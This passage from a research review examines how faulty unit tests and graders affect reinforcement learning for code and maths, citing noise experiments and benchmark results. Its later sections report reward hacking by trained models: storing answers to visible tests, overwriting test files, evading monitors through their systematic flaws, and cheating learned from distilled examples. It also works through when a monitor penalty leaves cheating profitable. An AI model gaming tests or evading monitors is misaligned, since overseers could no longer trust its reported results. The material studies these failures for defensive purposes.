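At an error rate of 20%, one group in five pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the average push is still 60% of the correct push. At 50%, the pushes cancel. Both error rates equal p here, so 1 − 2p is also J.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with this error pattern at several rates, using three to six seeds per rate. To avoid picking lucky checkpoints, they averaged each run's scores at steps 239 and 259.

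| Chance of a flip | Mean score late in training | Difference from no errors, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | – |
| 5% | 88.2% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.7) |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 15% | 88.5% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.7) |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 25% | 87.6% | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 (−107.3 to 0.3) |

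The average loss stays within one point up to 20% and reaches two points at 30%. The intervals include losses of up to about three points at 20% and four at 30%, and they don't account for the uncertainty from having only 90 problems. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which says that these averages don't establish a general threshold.

The losses are small compared with the total gain. The untrained model scored 48.7%, so the runs with 30% errors kept about 95% of the improvement, although their J was only 0.4. Rad and colleagues' runs kept 73% with a J of 0.7. Repetition is probably one reason for the difference. Each MBPP problem came up about 33 times by the end, which gave the errors many chances to cancel, while each problem in the other experiment came up only twice.

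Some of the gain in the MBPP experiment may come from the model learning to submit a program at all, rather than learning to write better code. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished its answer. The researchers never flipped the penalty for a missing code block, so the model could learn to submit a program even when the test results were useless. Plesner and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

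They also tried unequal error rates. For each group they made two independent random choices: with probability a, they turned every pass into a failure, and with probability b, every failure into a pass. If no answer in the group gets the format penalty, there are three possible results:

- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), neither change happens and the advantages are correct.
- With probability ab, both happen and every advantage changes sign.
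- With probability a + b − 2ab, only one happens. All the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero.

The expected advantage is (1 − a − b)A, which is again J times the correct advantage. But if a and b are both 20%, independent errors leave 64% of groups correct, reverse 4% and make 32% have no effect. Flipping each whole group with a probability of 20% leaves 80% correct and reverses 20%. Both methods have the same error rates and the same average update, but flipping whole groups doubles the variance of the updates. Swapping a and b changes nothing in this calculation, so the experiment can't show which kind of error does more harm.

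The formulas describe one group's average push before GRPO limits how far an update can change an answer's probability and before its optimizer rescales the update. Learning therefore may not slow by exactly the factor J.

### Two language models as judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test run with a language model that reads the program and predicts whether it will pass each test. Trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

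Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they saw. The smaller judge had lower precision, but that may be partly a result of the poor training, because precision also falls when a model writes fewer correct programs. Each judge was used in only one run and graded a different model's programs, so the comparison can't establish whether the rate or the pattern of the errors harmed training.

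Unlike the injected errors, the judges' errors should recur whenever a judge evaluates the same program again, because the researchers ran both judges with sampling randomness turned off. A model can learn to produce whatever such a judge wrongly accepts.

### Why a persistent false positive does not average out

If the suite that accepts 10% of wrong programs also accepts every correct one, and its errors are random, each kind of wrong program earns an average reward of 0.1 and correct programs earn 1. Over enough samples, training makes every kind of wrong program less likely relative to correct ones.

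Now suppose the suite accepts every program with one particular bug, found in a tenth of the wrong programs, and rejects all the other wrong ones. The false-positive rate is still 10% and J is still 0.9, but programs with the bug get a reward of 1 every time they are sampled. As training removes the other wrong programs, the bug accounts for a growing share of those that remain. Once all the remaining wrong programs have the bug, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0. If the model began with 50% correct programs and 5% with the bug, and the ratio between them stayed the same, it would end at 91% correct with a perfect training reward.

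Training can change the proportions of correct and buggy programs. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of solution earn equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start comes to dominate. A bug that always passes the tests earns as much as a correct program, so it should fade if some correct solution was more common at the start and dominate if the bug was. If the suite also rejects some correct programs, the bug earns more than they do and has an advantage from the start.

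This competition may be another reason the natural persistent errors in Zhang's MBPP experiment did so little harm, and why similar errors could do more harm on hard problems, where correct programs are rare.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic rather than code. The problems were sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact check was always available for comparison. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO for up to 500 steps, without repeating a problem. With the exact check, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

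They then added random errors to the check, as well as systematic errors that depended on some feature of the answer. Systematic errors have a wider effect than a bug that one problem's tests miss, because the same trick earns reward on every problem.

| Error added to the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay |
| Reject correct answers that use a common equation format | Delay |
| Reject every answer in English | Longer delay |
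| Accept wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Even severe false negatives caused only a delay, because the models could learn to avoid them. When the check rejected English, it rejected nearly every correct answer at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. But models can't always avoid false negatives. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a check rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, the model gets no signal on that class.

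By contrast, when the check produced false positives by accepting answers that were close enough, nearly every wrong answer was earning reward by about step 50. The rewards in a group were then usually all equal, and learning stalled.

The model trained with the keyword "Certainly" added the word and otherwise worked through the sum as usual, while the one trained with "python" wrote code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact check.

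The "python" run shows that J can mislead outside the theory's assumptions. The check accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below 0. Under the theory, accuracy should not have collapsed, but it did. The theory fails here because the model learns general approaches, and training favors those with higher average reward. At the start, an ordinary attempt was right about one time in five and earned about 0.2 on average, while any answer containing "python" earned 1.

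To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages those answers would get from an exact check. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained separate models with various three-token phrases as triggers:

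- Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- Common triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a positive one became more common during training and also led to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a negative one died out and did little harm.

A further experiment separates the effect of the pattern of errors from that of the rate. The original check accepted nearly correct answers on both sides of the true value, and the researchers narrowed it to accept them on only one side. The new check made strictly fewer errors but produced worse models, particularly for OLMo. This is likely because errors on both sides still pull the model towards the right answer, while errors on one side teach it to aim too high or too low.

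When every tenth step used an exact check, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, although the models mostly kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. Preventing the collapse required an exact check on every second step.

How much of this carries over to code is uncertain, because a program passes a unit test by producing the right outputs, not by containing a keyword. The nearest natural equivalent may be a test suite without large inputs, which accepts slow brute-force programs on many problems. Untrained models often write such programs, and the logic is usually right, so by analogy one would expect performance to plateau rather than collapse. Egashira and colleagues list code generation among the next things to test.

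### Wrong answer keys in mathematics and database queries

Improvement under a bad reward doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In the best-known example, from mathematics, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025). Gupta and Joshi report that its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, so the gain seems to depend on what Qwen had already learned. Researchers disagree about whether training brought out a style of reasoning Qwen already had or Qwen had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%.

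Shao and colleagues also reported that training on wrong answers alone came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were unusable, mostly because they were correct. They removed these answers and trained the same model again. It scored 9.0 points below a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Much of the apparent learning from wrong answers could therefore have been learning to format answers.

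The wrong answers in this experiment are persistent errors taken from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. The error rate still matters, since the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. But when Zhu and Kang applied a correction designed for random errors, it brought no consistent improvement, even with the true error rate.

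There was no total collapse either, even though every answer key was wrong. Each wrong key applied to only one problem, so no single trick worked on every problem the way "python" did.

In Zhu and Kang's other experiment, which is closer to programming, models wrote SQL database queries and earned reward when a query returned the same results as a reference query. The researchers checked 600 training examples and corrected 62% of them. Five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This shows that natural persistent errors can harm training. It doesn't show which kind of error was responsible, because a faulty reference query both rejects correct queries and accepts those that share its mistake.

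### Whether errors only slow learning down

The arithmetic experiment is the clearest example of a model catching up. With random errors, accuracy stayed below that of the clean run for much of training, then reached a similar level within the same 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo ended lower after the check rejected half of its correct answers.

The MBPP runs show little delay at moderate error rates. Qwen3 8B took 209 steps on average to reach its best score, both without errors and with 10% of groups flipped. GLM4 9B took 159 steps without errors and 212 with them, but the number varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Some runs were still improving after step 259, so the late scores may not be final.

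Other mathematics experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarize fit less well with the idea that errors only delay learning. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions left Qwen2.5-7B at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. In another experiment, a rule-based checker that rejected some correct answers slowed early learning and also lowered the model's final score, to 51.8 from 54.5.

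The largest losses from random errors, up to 30.7 points, came from an experiment with a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. The experiment also left out GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the model, and restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. Some of the loss could be a delay that more training would make up, since the number of passes was fixed. Some could also be permanent, because with a KL penalty even Rad and colleagues' equation gives a lower final accuracy when J is lower.

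## Whether accepting wrong code or rejecting correct code costs more

A suite that rejects 10% of correct programs has the same Youden's index (J) as one that accepts 10% of wrong programs. Under the theory for random errors, both still push the model in the right direction, but a false positive reinforces a wrong program, while a false negative withholds reward from a correct one. False negatives matter most on hard problems, where a group of sampled programs may contain only one correct program and gives no training signal if the suite rejects it.

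### Eight attempts at a hard problem

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a correct program, and the trainer samples programs in groups of eight. All eight are wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so even with a perfect suite, only about 34% of groups contain a program that passes. If the suite rejects 40% of correct programs, each program's chance of passing falls to 3%, and only 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, of groups contain one that passes.

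If 50 of every 1,000 programs are correct, a test suite that accepts all the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones will reward 50 correct programs and about 47 wrong ones. Almost half of its rewards (49%) therefore go to wrong code.

| | Perfect suite | Rejects 40% of correct programs | Accepts 5% of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reward a correct program | 34% | 22% | 34% |
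| Groups that reward only wrong programs | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Groups with no reward at all | 66% | 78% | 44% |
| Share of rewards paid to wrong code | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Total advantage of correct programs, per group | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The last row shows the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct programs in an average group. By this measure the rejecting suite does more harm, since it keeps only 62% of the perfect suite's push towards correct code, while the accepting suite keeps 90%. This is true even though the rejecting suite misjudges 2% of all programs and the accepting suite almost 5%, because correct programs are so rare here that rejecting one removes much of that push.

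The accepting suite looks this good only if its errors are random. If the wrong programs it accepts all share one bug, programs with that bug receive a total advantage of 0.80 per group, nearly as much as correct code, and the bug can become more common along with correct code.

False negatives can persist too. A 40% rejection rate could mean that 40% of problems have a faulty test that no correct program passes, while the rest have perfect suites. About 20% of groups would then contain a success, close to the 22% in the table, but the model would never get a useful signal on the problems with faulty tests, however often they came up.

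More sampling makes up for random false negatives. With 14 rollouts per problem instead of eight, at least one rollout passes the rejecting suite in 35% of groups. Extra rollouts don't change the share of rewards that go to wrong code under the accepting suite, and they don't help when a test fails every correct program.

Both errors matter much less on easier problems. If half of the model's programs are correct, the suite that rejects some correct code still passes at least one correct program in 94% of groups of eight, and the suite that accepts some wrong code gives it less than 5% of the rewards. Error rates may also rise with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker that works without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

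### When stronger tests reject correct programs

Adding tests can make a suite accept less wrong code but reject more correct code. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to write faster programs, and first had to strengthen the tests in CodeContests. A language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. They accepted a batch of 15 tests only if at least two of those solutions agreed on every output.

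They then measured the new tests' effect on 257 problems before any further filtering. The share of wrong human programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11% on average, but the share of correct ones that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The 99.99% figure is high by construction, because the researchers had counted a program as correct only if it passed the original tests.

Some of the newly rejected programs may have bugs that the original tests missed, so the rise in false negatives is probably smaller than ten percentage points.

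On a problem with these average rates, where the model is right 5% of the time, the tradeoff looks worthwhile. The share of rewards that go to wrong code falls from 61% to 31%, while the share of eight-rollout groups in which a correct program earns a reward falls only from 34% to 31%. But the losses are very uneven. The acceptance rate for correct programs didn't change on 121 of the 257 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20. On those 20, a correct program would earn a reward in fewer than one group in five.

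Chambon and colleagues therefore filter at three levels:

- **Tests.** They drop a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. To avoid gutting a suite, they remove at most 25% of a problem's new tests for timeouts and 30% of the remainder for other failures.
- **Programs.** They stop counting a program as correct if it fails the filtered suite, and stop using a wrong program as a check if it passes.
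- **Problems.** They drop a problem if fewer than five correct programs remain, if more than 25% of its correct programs have gone, or if the suite still accepts more than 5% of the original wrong programs.

These limits allow a suite to reject correct programs at five times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This is less lopsided than the ratio alone implies, because wrong programs are much more common on hard problems. At a 5% success rate, a suite at both limits would still give 56% of its rewards to wrong code, and 26% of groups would contain at least one rewarded correct program.

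Tighter limits would leave fewer problems. The researchers point out that those left could be mainly the ones whose original tests were already adequate, because hard problems with many near-misses are the most likely to fail the filter.

They also trained three models on the same 1,000 or so problems, once with the original tests and once with the added correctness tests. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with results for the original tests first.

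| Model | The researchers' own test problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 → 46.7 | 44.2 → 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.8 → 56.4 | 52.7 → 50.7 |
| CWM 32B | 69.8 → 71.5 | 56.4 → 55.3 |

The added tests raised every model's score on problems whose tests had been strengthened in the same way, but lowered every model's score on the independent benchmark. In the eight comparisons by Wang, He, Fu, Ye and their colleagues, by contrast, the newer tests always gave the higher LiveCodeBench score. One possible explanation is that the added tests reject some correct programs and the models learned those tests' quirks.

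The drops are small, though. The researchers estimate that, on their own test problems, two single runs of the 7B model must differ by about 2.0 points to stand out from the variation between runs. They give no such estimate for LiveCodeBench. The 7B model's loss is 1.6 points when programs may run for ten seconds but only 0.2 when they must finish in half a second, so most of the solutions it lost were slow. The researchers don't report how often the final suites wrongly pass or fail the models' own programs, so the result can't show that false negatives outweighed the benefit of catching more bugs.

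Tests for larger programs can also reject correct code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding-agent tasks in which language models wrote new tests to close loopholes. Of these tests, 61.9% wrongly rejected the reference fix.

### Recovering lost successes in mathematics

The most direct evidence on the harm from false negatives comes from mathematics, where rule-based checkers compare the model's final answer with a stored one and often reject correct answers because of their wording or notation. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one popular checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

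They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult questions, using eight rollouts per question. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions. The true figure was 35%, according to two larger language models. The checker had therefore rejected every correct answer on 15% of the questions, a somewhat larger loss than the 12 points in the worked example.

TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks each rejected answer and can reverse the rejection. It raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

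Nearly all of the first model's gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from questions with hard-to-check answers. Its score there rose by 10.0 points, while its average on the other three rose by 0.2. For the mathematics model, the corresponding gains were 6.4 and 1.6 points. Recovering false negatives therefore helped most on the kind of question where the checker had been rejecting correct answers. The researchers chose training questions on which false negatives occurred, so training on a typical dataset would probably produce a smaller gain. But they scored the other three benchmarks with the original checker, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

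*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the CodeContests-O group) also works mainly in mathematics. One of its two methods corrects for how often the checker rejects correct answers, without identifying which ones. It subtracts the share of correct answers the checker accepts (its TPR) from every reward. If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers, an accepted answer counts as +0.4 and a rejected one as −0.6. A correct answer then averages 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, while a wrong answer that the checker always rejects gets −0.6. The method uses these values in place of GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, would cancel the correction.

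Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training through appeals, in which a small language model such as TinyV re-examines a random sample of the rejected answers. If the model re-examines 10% of them and overturns 20 rejections, the estimated total is 200 false negatives. If the original checker accepted 300 answers, the estimated false-negative rate is 200 ÷ (300 + 200), or 40%.

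Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they injected false negatives that depended on an answer's format. With real checkers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the uncorrected reward.

These gains don't directly measure how much false negatives hurt training, because the correction can't restore the reward for a particular correct answer that the checker rejected. If the checker rejects all eight answers in a group, each gets −0.6, including any correct one, whereas GRPO would have given each zero. Some of the improvement may come from treating such groups differently. TinyV's gains are easier to interpret because it changes the verdicts, though Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

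It is also uncertain how far either result applies to code. In mathematics, a model can often avoid a false negative by writing its answer in the form the checker accepts, but when a unit test requires the wrong output, a program can pass only by reproducing the mistake. Rule-based checkers in mathematics also rarely accept wrong answers, so neither experiment can show whether false positives would have done more harm.

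### Changing one error at a time

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) compares the effects of false positives and false negatives in self-rewarding training, where the reward comes from the model itself rather than a test suite. In one experiment, a trusted grader corrected only some of the errors in that reward. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 74.8% after correcting every false negative and 96.0% after correcting every false positive. Correcting just 30% of the false positives gave 75.4%, slightly more than correcting all the false negatives.

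The sizes of these gains depend partly on the number of errors of each kind. But in a separate experiment with the same total amount of injected error, false positives were again much more harmful. The difference may be smaller with unit tests. A model that grades itself tends to accept the wrong answers it already tends to give, so its false positives reinforce its existing mistakes. The wrong code that a test suite accepts may not match the model's usual mistakes as closely.

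For code, the clearest comparison of the two error rates comes from two runs by Rad and colleagues, both with a J of 0.3. Rejecting 70% of correct programs lowered accuracy by 4.8 points relative to the clean run, while accepting 70% of wrong ones lowered it by 6.2. They conclude that false negatives are easier to tolerate "in this regime".

Equal error rates can still produce different numbers of mistakes. If the untrained model solved about 13% of the training problems, as it did of the held-out ones, the first setting wrongly rejected 9% of all programs at the start, and the second wrongly accepted 61%. On that assumption, each false negative did about five times as much damage as each false positive, as one would expect when correct programs are scarce.

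Rad and colleagues cite their theory in support of the result, but the part they cite, on how false negatives slow the last stage of learning, implies the opposite. Their equation does explain the ordering early in training. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is about 0.19 when the suite rejects most correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts most wrong ones. For the same J, the gap between correct and wrong programs is therefore 2.3 times as large in the first setting. An exact calculation for groups of eight, the size they used, lowers this ratio to about 1.25.

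The equation also predicts that the order reverses once the model is right more than half the time. False negatives would then make rewards more varied than false positives at the same rate, and would slow learning more. The experiment didn't test this range, since even the clean run reached only 20.8%. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal rates with a stronger model, but they changed the verdicts of whole groups together, which makes the two rates interchangeable.

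### Natural errors in code

Experiments that inject random errors don't capture the way real errors persist, and each experiment with natural errors varies only part of what a full comparison would need to vary. The 2.8-point gain from Shi and colleagues' CodeHacker tests is an estimate of the harm from false positives, since little else changed. The nearest counterpart for false negatives is the 1.8-point loss in the RobustTests run without a validator. But that experiment used a much larger model and a different test suite, and invalid tests can also affect which wrong programs pass.

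The work by Zhang, Xu and colleagues on software repair comes closest to testing both errors in one study. Replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised scores by more than two points, while adding tests that caught wrong fixes barely changed them. These results suggest that false negatives do more harm, although the first change also gave the model different tasks, and the second left most of the false positives in place.

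Other comparisons, including the one with CodeContests+ and the MBPP experiment by Zhang, changed both kinds of error at once.

None of these experiments separately measures the harm from accepting wrong code and the harm from rejecting correct code, using natural errors on the same problems. To do that, researchers would need one trusted test suite and two damaged copies. Deleting valid tests from the first copy would add only false positives, and adding tests with known wrong outputs to the second would add only false negatives. Zhang's audit already supplies some real examples of tests with wrong outputs. The researchers would then train the same model separately with each of the three suites. They would match the damaged copies on both error rate and the number of programs misjudged, because in the results of Rad and colleagues, which error does more harm depends on which of these is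 held equal.

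## Whether weak tests make models exploit them

Researchers often call false positives "reward hacking", but the term covers three different things:

- An honest error is a genuine attempt at the problem with a bug that no test triggers.
- Test fitting means writing a program to suit the known tests instead of the problem, for example by storing their expected answers.
- Tampering means interfering with the grader, for example by changing the tests or the code that runs them.

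Stricter tests help against honest errors and test fitting. A new test catches an honest error if it triggers the bug, and it catches a fitted program if the expected answer wasn't available to the model. Stricter tests don't help against tampering, because a program that can replace the tests will pass no matter how many there are. Preventing tampering requires a protected grader, which the submitted program can't access or change.

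The line between honest errors and test fitting isn't sharp. In *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a program that searched exhaustively on small inputs and printed 0 on large ones, on the assumption that the answer to most large tests was 0. They call this a heuristic solution and count it separately from hacking.

Running a stronger suite also doesn't distinguish hacks from heuristic solutions or honest errors. Gabor and colleagues examined 14 programs that passed the tests an agent could see but failed hidden ones. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Programs that pass a weak suite but fail a strong one are therefore false positives, and someone has to read them to learn how many involve cheating. In Zhang's MBPP runs, false positives' share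 of the reward stayed flat, which fits honest errors better than growing exploitation.

### Two graders for the same tasks

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether training with a lenient grader leads models to exploit it. The tasks are logic puzzles. The model gets descriptions of some trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

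The lenient grader checks only that the rule gives the listed trains the right labels, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes. The strict grader renames the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names fails while a real rule still works.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, differing only in the grader, and scored each copy with both graders. In the lenient run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the lenient score kept climbing while the strict one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero throughout. There was only one run per grader, so the step at which the model starts exploiting the lenient grader could easily vary, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance.

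The puzzles resemble programming tasks because the answer is a short logic program that the grader runs on examples. Listing the trains is much like storing a test's expected outputs. But the model sees every test case and its answer in the puzzle itself. In reinforcement learning for code, the model usually sees a few sample tests at most, so it has far fewer answers to store. The experiment is therefore good evidence about graders that reward matching visible examples, but weak evidence about small suites of hidden tests.

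Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these puzzles, in 20 levels of difficulty, to a range of finished models. Only 40 of the almost 500 shortcuts they found were in the ten easier levels. They conclude that models trained with RLVR take shortcuts and other models don't, but their results are more mixed, since Olmo-3 took none at either 7 or 32 billion parameters. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. That number is small, but the difference suggests that short experiments can miss exploitation that appears later.

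### From honest errors to stored answers

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies test fitting on ordinary programming problems. It uses 325 recorded reinforcement learning runs to predict when cheating takes over, meaning the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

In 20 of these runs, the prompt included a problem's example tests, and a program earned full reward for passing either the complete suite or just the examples. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters for up to 400 steps on 950 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Among the programs that passed only the examples, honest errors were fairly common and clear cases of stored answers were much rarer, but the stored answers eventually dominated training.

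Zhang looked for this change on MBPP and didn't find it. A likely reason for the change is that an accidental bug earns reward only when the examples happen not to trigger it, while storing the answers earns reward on every problem. A habit that is rewarded on every problem can spread from one to the next, as in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

The set-up made test fitting unusually easy, though. The researchers prompted the model to write minimal code that passes the examples, which may have encouraged it to store answers. Every training setting also included some loophole, so there is no matching run in which only passing the complete suite earned reward.

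### Programs that can replace their tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) uses a LeetCode environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests. Earlier runs in this environment compared training with and without the ability to overwrite tests, on the same 992 medium and hard problems. Each run used GRPO for 200 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, and each setting had three runs. The prompt never mentioned that a program could overwrite its tests.

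Before training, the model tampered with the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the weakness, cheating programs outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, 79% of the trained models' answers passed only by tampering, and another 14% solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests. In runs without the weakness, the tampering rate stayed at about zero.

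GRPO helps to explain how such a rare behaviour became dominant. Each step used 256 programs, so at the initial rate an attempt would occur about once every four steps. But on a hard problem, the other 15 programs in the group often all fail, and an attempt that is the only success among the 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. A few successes with advantages this large can make further attempts more likely.

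Stricter tests wouldn't have prevented any of this. The real suites typically had dozens of tests per problem, and the cheating programs avoided all of them. Late in training, some models became less likely to include a correct solution, since tampering already earned the full reward.

Deng and colleagues used the same kind of weakness in most of their runs and found that how soon cheating takes over depends on several training choices:

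- More rollouts per problem brought it on earlier, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. Extra rollouts can make up for random false negatives, so the same change can help with one fault in the grader and do harm with another.
- Starting with easy problems also brought it on earlier than many other orderings did. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct programs are there to compete with the exploit.
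- A model that cheated more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner.

They also used their predictions to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Wong and Engels similarly find that including easier problems in training can reduce cheating. Both results fit the idea that correct programs and exploits compete for the same reward. But a better ordering only delays the takeover, because the exploit still earns reward.

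### Penalties for cheating that someone detects

If the designers can't close a loophole, they can add a monitor that looks for cheating and penalize the programs it flags. In the LeetCode environment, a monitor that was always right kept cheating at about zero, and the model learned to program at least as well as in runs without the loophole. When the monitor was right only 90% of the time, one of three runs still ended with a high rate of cheating.

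The arithmetic of that failure is simple. A program earned 3 for passing and 0.5 for using the right format, and the penalty for cheating was 3. A cheating program that the monitor caught therefore kept 0.5, the same as an honest program that failed. One that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating programs, they earn

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, so on a problem that the model can't solve, cheating still pays better than trying and failing. With a penalty of 4, the average would be −0.1, but honest programs that the monitor flags by mistake would lose more too.

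A monitor's accuracy can also change during training. Wong and Engels report that models learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Adding a monitor doesn't remove the original problem, because a monitor is also a grader with false negatives and false positives. Closing the loophole does remove it, but designers can only close loopholes they know about.

### Cheating learned before reinforcement learning

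Not every model discovers an exploit by itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can earn reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or changing the test.

An untouched test makes no grading errors, because it checks the arithmetic exactly and confirms that the solution uses each number once. Its Youden's index would be 1 on any set of programs that don't change the files. All the cheating in this experiment is tampering, which the researchers can count exactly with a separate copy of the check.

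The researchers first trained eight models with GRPO directly. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game. They then took the models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 worked examples by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. In about 1.2% of these examples, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated.

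Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but their cheating rates were over 96% by the end. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero, and those of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a follow-up with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in all three cases. The smaller models' resistance therefore depended partly on how rarely they had seen cheating.

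When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter version lowered the share of puzzles solved to zero.

The reinforcement learning environment was equally exploitable in all these runs, so the experiment measures the effect of the earlier examples, not of the weak grader. But a weak grader also let the cheating examples into the data. The researchers had kept every o4-mini example that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, and these included the ones that cheated. An unprotected grader can therefore do harm when it is used to filter training data, before it is used as a reward.

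The trained models also cheated on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests each, and asked a language model to judge which of the programs that passed those tests were cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, but the increase is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

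On HumanEval, the models cheated by storing answers to the visible tests, although in the game they had mostly learned to alter files. So a model that learns to tamper in one environment may become more likely to fit its code to the visible tests in another, where stricter hidden tests would catch the cheating.

### Models that hardly learned to cheat

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to get models to exploit their graders. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems around 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable grader, and a secure grader checks which programs really work. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

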